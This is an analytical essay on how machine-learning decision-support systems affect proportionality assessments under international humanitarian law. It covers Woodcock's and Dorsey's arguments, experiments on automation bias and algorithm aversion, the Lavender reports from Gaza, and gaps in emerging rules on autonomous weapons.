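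Article 50 of the First Additional Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. SIPRI also cites the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which says that a commander with even slight doubt when identifying a target must seek more information. A flag that is wrong two times in three leaves far more than slight doubt. Staff could reasonably use it to decide where to look next, but not to remove anyone from the count of civilians.

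### What the thesis adds

In her thesis, Woodcock extends the argument from proportionality to legal assessments in targeting generally. She describes three ways machine learning can change these assessments. It can put facts in a new context, bring numbers into standards that call for qualitative judgment, and reshape legal categories through what she calls "statistical normalisation". The University of Amsterdam will release the full text in March 2028. Until then, the public account of her argument is the abstract and her 2026 interview.

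The missing civilians fit the first of these changes, since the people in the town are the same but the commander sees them already sorted into groups. The second change is less clearly new. Armed forces used computers to estimate civilian deaths before machine learning, and some scholars think the legal test already encouraged people to calculate. Software could still strengthen the habit of calculating, because if it supplies a precise figure for deaths and nothing on the broken water main, the staff may spend the meeting discussing the figure.

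The third change would probably be the hardest to notice. In the interview, Woodcock said that people may interpret categories such as "civilian" and "soldier" in new ways when AI continually sorts people into them. Suppose the software gives everyone a score and flags those above 0.7. If a technician lowers the threshold to 0.6 to catch more fighters, the staff will immediately treat more people as fighters, even though the law hasn't changed and no legal adviser has approved a wider definition. After a few years, officers might come to think of a fighter as someone with a high score. According to the abstract, machine learning can bring about such changes, but finding out how often it does would require studying officers and their legal advisers over time.

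### When an error counts as reasonable

A commander who hits the wrong people by mistake may not have broken the law. According to SIPRI, states and experts appear to agree that unintended incidents with autonomous weapons are not violations if at least two conditions are met: the harm came from an error that nobody intended or foresaw, and the attacking side took due care to follow the rules. The exact standard of care is unclear, and IHL sets no maximum failure rate for a weapon. Some lawyers think that attacking civilians by honest mistake still breaches the duty to distinguish them from military targets.

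Woodcock worries that this excuse covers machine learning errors too easily. Such systems normally make errors, but they are too opaque for a commander to foresee a particular one. She said in the University of Amsterdam interview that the errors can therefore "become reasonable". The same fault could then harm civilians in hundreds of strikes, each excusable on its own.

This is a serious problem, but existing law has a better answer to it than she suggests. Anyone who knows the error rates, and roughly how many fighters there are, can foresee that about 95 of the flagged people in the invented town are civilians, even though nobody can foresee which ones. The proportionality rule is about the harm an attacker may expect, so a known error rate belongs in the estimate, and a commander who ignores it has made a foreseeable mistake.

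The legal question is harder when nobody measured the error rate, or when the developers knew it and never passed it on. The commander's duty to collect the available information covers part of this problem, but it is hard to apply if the main neglect took place in a procurement office three years before the strike. It would help to require armed forces to measure a system's errors where they use it and to give the results to the people planning attacks, because the planners could then hardly call those errors unforeseeable.

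What counts as reasonable could also change more gradually, as relying on the software becomes normal in every headquarters. An officer who insisted on checking each flag might start to look unreasonably slow.

### Time to doubt

Woodcock advises commanders to preserve "space to hesitate", meaning room to use their knowledge, experience, intuition and values when they decide about people's lives. She thinks the use and speed of AI can close that space. In his foreword to *Speed, Scale and Disregard* by McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026), Jan Egeland, who heads the Norwegian Refugee Council, writes that AI systems can generate potential targets faster than people can accurately validate them.

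Hesitation is risky in war, since a rocket launcher that the staff leave alone for an hour may fire in the meantime. It is also useful only if people can find something out while they wait. An hour might be enough for an analyst to check the video for what each of the 14 flagged people in the strike area was carrying, but looking at the same labels again would leave the estimate as wrong as before. So the space for hesitation that Woodcock wants has to include analysts, access to the original evidence, and a commander who is willing to call off the attack.

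### Could better information protect civilians?

Commanders misjudge civilian presence even without AI, and better software could reduce their mistakes. The Asser Institute summarises proponents' argument that AI's superior speed, accuracy and certainty improve compliance with IHL.

The invented town shows how this could be true even of rather poor software. Suppose that 250 residents are men of fighting age, including all 50 fighters, and that staff without the software would treat all 250 as fighters. They would leave 200 civilians out of the count, compared with 95 for the software. But if the staff would otherwise have treated everyone as a civilian unless they had specific evidence about that person, the software would make their estimate much worse. To judge whether the software helps, we therefore need to know what the staff would have done without it, as well as its 90% accuracy.

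The effect also depends on the kind of information. A program that searches for civilians the staff have overlooked, such as a family that moved into a house after the last drone flight, would mostly add people to the estimate. Its false alarms would mainly make the staff more cautious. But the staff could still wrongly treat a blank result as proof that nobody is there, which is the danger in the Gaza phone data.

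Public evidence of a benefit is weak so far. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Project Maven, the US programme that led to the Maven Smart System, reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), the Airwars version of the investigation, says the analysis covers early experiments with military AI in Somalia. A rise in civilian deaths after the software arrived doesn't prove that the software caused it, because the number or type of strikes may also have changed. Today's systems are also very different. Still, advocates who say that AI has already made strikes safer need evidence. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) says that new military technologies in general often increase the risks to civilians instead of making battlefields safer.

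Woodcock's argument is compatible with using information systems that help. She supports rigorous testing and calls for awareness and caution instead of a ban. In the earlier Asser Institute interview, she said she wanted to understand whether people can design such technology to account for the law and human agency. A program could meet much of her concern if its developers had measured its errors in similar conditions and the staff could check the evidence behind each label. A program that gave the commander only a total, with the people it had labelled as fighters already removed, would be much harder to defend.

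## How has the argument been received, and does evidence on automation bias support it?

Woodcock's warnings depend partly on how much commanders trust the software. If they distrusted every output, a bad recommendation would do little damage, and someone would soon check for civilians missing from the count. Most of the lawyers who have taken up her work expect commanders to defer to the software, but experiments so far only partly support this expectation.

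### Who has taken up the argument

Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University has made the most use of Woodcock's work. In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2025), she borrows Woodcock's idea that software changes the "choice architectures" of targeting. She also cites Woodcock's warnings that AI removes useful friction from human judgment and adds new forms of bias to decisions that were already biased.

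The phrase "choice architectures" appears in the abstract of Woodcock's thesis, *Human-machine (learning) interactions*, but not in her 2024 article. The article doesn't contain the phrase about friction either. Dorsey had a chapter of the thesis before its defence. An earlier policy note, *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey 2025), cites that chapter for changes in how decisions are structured. It cites the article for broader worries about human-machine interaction and about software that turns civilian harm into figures. So the idea Dorsey relies on probably comes from the thesis, which most readers can't yet check.

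Dorsey is also a close colleague of Woodcock's, and they wrote together on AI-enabled targeting in 2026. Marta Bo, Dorsey's co-author on *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), works at the Asser Institute, as Woodcock does. Their article argues that people wrongly regard such systems as harmless tools, when the systems already help to identify, select and nominate targets. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, makes a related argument that AI is making the vaguer parts of targeting law more mechanical. Others evidently share Woodcock's concern, but agreement among colleagues is weak evidence that she is right.

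Woodcock's article has drawn little direct criticism. The most relevant challenge comes from Yahli Shereshevsky, a legal scholar at the University of Haifa, who disputes the assumption about deference without naming her.

### Casualty limits and anchoring

Dorsey argues largely from history. During the Vietnam War, the US military measured its progress by scoring hamlets on factors such as enemy presence and government control. The scores looked precise, but they came from subjective and sometimes manipulated reports. Dorsey sees the same habit in later programs for estimating civilian deaths, and thinks AI will strengthen it. She calls the underlying mistake the "quantification fallacy", the belief that measurable inputs can capture the moral and legal difficulties of war.

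Her main example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander must ask a higher headquarters for approval. The six-death limit for the bridge would be a cut-off value if exceeding it required such approval. American limits have reportedly ranged from zero to thirty, though the Pentagon had dropped cut-off values from its doctrine by 2018. Geoffrey Corn, an American scholar of military law, says the numbers were only meant to send harder cases up the chain of command, never to define what is lawful. Dorsey replies that they still influence what officers regard as acceptable.

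This could happen through anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure one hears. Suppose the program estimates five deaths beside the bridge, and an analyst then notices eight more people sheltering in one of the houses. The staff should raise the estimate to thirteen, but they might settle on nine. The cut-off can also act as an anchor. Five deaths seem modest when the limit is ten and alarming when it is zero, although the legal test is the same.

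An officer's first guess could anchor the staff just as well as AI software could, and Dorsey did not compare commanders with and without the software. The more plausible difference is that software can supply a first figure for every attack before anyone has looked at the evidence.

Some of Dorsey's technical claims are also too strong. According to *Proportionality under Pressure*, deterministic data processing leaves no room for uncertainty or incomplete intelligence, but many machine-learning models return probabilities. A program can give a range, such as three to fifteen probable deaths from a strike, as easily as a single figure of five, though the staff might not pay attention to the range.

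Dorsey's best practical proposal is to compare the harm estimated before each strike with the harm found afterwards, using the same measures for both. An armed force that did this could discover that its estimates were regularly too low, whether because of anchoring, bad software or poor intelligence. Dorsey objects to letting numbers determine what harm is excessive, but her proposal depends on counting, so it is hard to read her as opposing all use of numbers.

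### Do people follow bad advice?

Woodcock gives automation bias one paragraph in her article. She mentions over-trust, confirmation bias and loss of skill, but reports no experiments. Researchers also study the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice when they should follow it.

Aversion to automation can also kill civilians. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification in favor of their own mistaken judgment.

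Two of these researchers, Horowitz and Kahn, had already studied both problems in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants saw a partly obscured picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of its wings and tail, whether it belonged to their own military or to an enemy. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. Automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

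In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who had also attended university and were no older than 25. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, where participants could check the picture against a guide. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated that when the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in 8.3% of cases and the civilians in 18.2%.

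Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, though they cannot prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, and people who choose a military academy may differ from other students in ways the adjustment did not account for. Still, the result counts against the idea that soldiers are especially prone to obey machines.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more is normally sensible, but in this experiment the researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the label didn't indicate how accurate the advice was. Relying on such a label could also mislead a commander whose software passed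 its tests in a dry region in summer and is now counting people in a town in winter.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This is probably not strong evidence of too little trust, because the figure seems to include rounds where the cadet had already given the right answer, the AI agreed, and the cadet left the answer alone. The calculation uses 516 cadet trials, which is about the number of easy rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. If about half of that advice was correct, the cadets would have "rejected" nearly nine-tenths of the correct advice, which is hard to believe unless most of them had been right from the start. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

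Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found more deference. In two experiments, participants identified people as enemy combatants or civilians under uncertainty and decided whether to kill them. When a robot disagreed, participants reversed their identifications, even though it disagreed at random. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen, and participants trusted the most humanlike version only modestly more than the least humanlike one.

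The uncertainty may explain much of the contrast with West Point. People who can check a wing against a guide have a reason to keep their own answer, while people unsure of what they saw may treat any second opinion as evidence. Staff looking at blurred drone video would often be unsure of what they saw.

Both tasks resemble only the part of a proportionality assessment that involves identifying what something is, which has a correct answer. They do not involve judging whether five deaths are too many for a two-day delay. They are therefore more relevant to information systems, where a wrong label removes a civilian from the estimate, than to a system that recommends a verdict.

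*Robots in the moral loop* comes closer to the second case. In this field study, participants received advice from a robot or a human on military decisions that set the number of deaths against moral principles. Many of those advised by the robot doubted its moral understanding, and one called it "useful for intel". None reported following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave reasons of their own. But people can be influenced by advice and still sincerely believe they reached the conclusion themselves, so these reports cannot rule out automation bias.

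### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The most relevant experiments are reported in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments on decisions about collateral damage, with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", according to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*.

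Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes one study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky says the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

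The finding that soldiers are most suspicious of the machine when many civilians might die is hard to reconcile with Woodcock and Dorsey's account of deference, if that account is meant to hold in general. Those are the cases in which a proportionality assessment matters most. Legal writers should stop treating automation bias as an established fact about targeting.

But the comparison shows only that the participants trusted the software less than they trusted people, not that they scrutinised it enough. If they accepted human intelligence far too readily, they could still have trusted the software too much. To measure automation bias directly, researchers would have to include bad recommendations and see how many participants caught them, as Kahn and colleagues did with aircraft. Experts disagree about which attacks are disproportionate, so it would be easier to plant a factual error, such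 as a house wrongly marked as empty, than a wrong judgement about proportionality.

The effect of the extra detail is also ambiguous. The researchers say that explanations led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully, which would support Woodcock's demand that commanders receive an explanation. But closing the gap in approvals is an improvement only if participants should have approved the additional strikes.

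No survey reproduces the conditions that worry Woodcock most. An officer in a long campaign may see hundreds of recommendations from the same system, most of them apparently sound. A 2016 review of research on automation bias, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The cadets had a new adviser whose advice was wrong at random. After a month with software that is right 95% of the time, they might become less cautious and more likely to accept its wrong recommendations.

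Software can also influence commanders who do not defer to it, by determining which options they see. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) called this "decision space construction" and argued that it is the more important danger. Suppose a program proposes three ways to bomb the bridge but omits a strike on an open stretch of road two kilometres away, which would delay the ammunition almost as long and endanger nobody. The commander could examine all three proposals sceptically, reject the worst two, and still kill five people unnecessarily. This effect is close to Woodcock's later idea of choice architectures. The experiments on advice did not test it, but researchers could do so by giving similar staffs different sets of options.

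### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Many people's impression of automation bias in war comes from reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving it. One operator told him that troops could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, killing up to 20 civilians, "even without special permission". Dorsey quotes this as an example of a casualty cut-off in use.

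The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute this account. In a statement carried by Today in the Markets, they described the system as a database that human analysts used to verify targets already identified. They said their procedures require an assessment of the expected military advantage and collateral damage for each target. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the *Washington Post*, also think the early claim that decisions took seconds was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

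The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an officer under pressure can complete a required individual assessment in 20 seconds. We cannot infer how carefully people followed the rule from its existence, or how common the worst practice was from anonymous testimony. Records of how long officers spent on each target, and how many they rejected, would help settle the matter.

Even if the reports are right, they may not describe automation bias. According to the NZ Herald, a former IDF legal adviser said that in 2014 the acceptable ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. The Israeli group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimonies, put it at about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member in the recent war. The IDF say that their assessments follow the law. If the ratio did rise that far, people in command chose to raise it, and their choice would explain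 the result without any bias towards machines. An officer who approves quickly because superiors ordered it is following policy, so training that officer to be more sceptical of software would achieve little.

Software still mattered in this account because it supplied the civilian estimate that was compared with the limit. Sources told the newspaper that data-mining programs used drone images and phone signals to estimate how many civilians were at risk. A permissive limit and an undercount would make each other worse. If the limit is 15 and the program misses half of the civilians in a building, a strike that appears to meet the limit could kill 30.

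Shereshevsky worries more about the number of targets than about people deferring to the software. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and in the past armed forces could not find and attack every lawful target. He imagines people identifying a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system generating fifty in a day. Even if every proportionality assessment were sound, total civilian deaths could rise enormously. He admits that this argument is theoretical, and that a state determined to bomb widely might do so without AI.

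### Rules for systems that only advise

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany have proposed stricter proportionality rules for strikes that rely on decision-support systems. One option is to presume a strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Dorsey distrusts this kind of number, but its purpose here would be to make it harder for a commander to proceed above it, whereas a cut-off value lets a commander proceed below it without asking anyone. As with the six-death limit for the bridge, a number below the threshold should not count as permission.

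The ICRC's concerns overlap with Woodcock's. In 2026 it expressed doubts about whether new military technology makes war safer for civilians. In a 2024 report that Dorsey quotes, it warned that algorithms trained on overly permissive targeting rules would lead to civilian deaths at greater speed and on a larger scale. Wen Zhou and Anna Rosalie Greipl, writing on the ICRC's law and policy blog in 2024, accepted that decision-support systems can provide valuable input to legally required decisions, but said they should never replace human judgment. Woodcock would probably agree, but it is hard to say when input has become replacement, since a person formally approves the strike in both cases.

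Woodcock expected new regulation to leave out these systems, and so far she has largely been right. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, is broader but is not a treaty. It urges states to reduce automation bias by training the people who use or approve military AI.

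On 21 November 2026, governments meeting at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026) reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. SIPRI (2025) had already noted the need to consider how decision-support systems fit into such discussions.

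Software that only advises commanders will probably remain outside the new rules. A draft definition from the Geneva talks in November 2024, which Dorsey reproduces, covers systems that can identify or select a target and also engage it "without intervention by a human user". Software that only informs a commander falls outside this definition because it does not engage targets. So would a system that finds the target, estimates the deaths and recommends the weapon, if an officer has to approve the strike, even if the officer takes only 20 seconds to do so. Unless the drafters change this, an armed force could avoid the new rules by having a person approve each strike, without giving that person the time or evidence to make a judgment.
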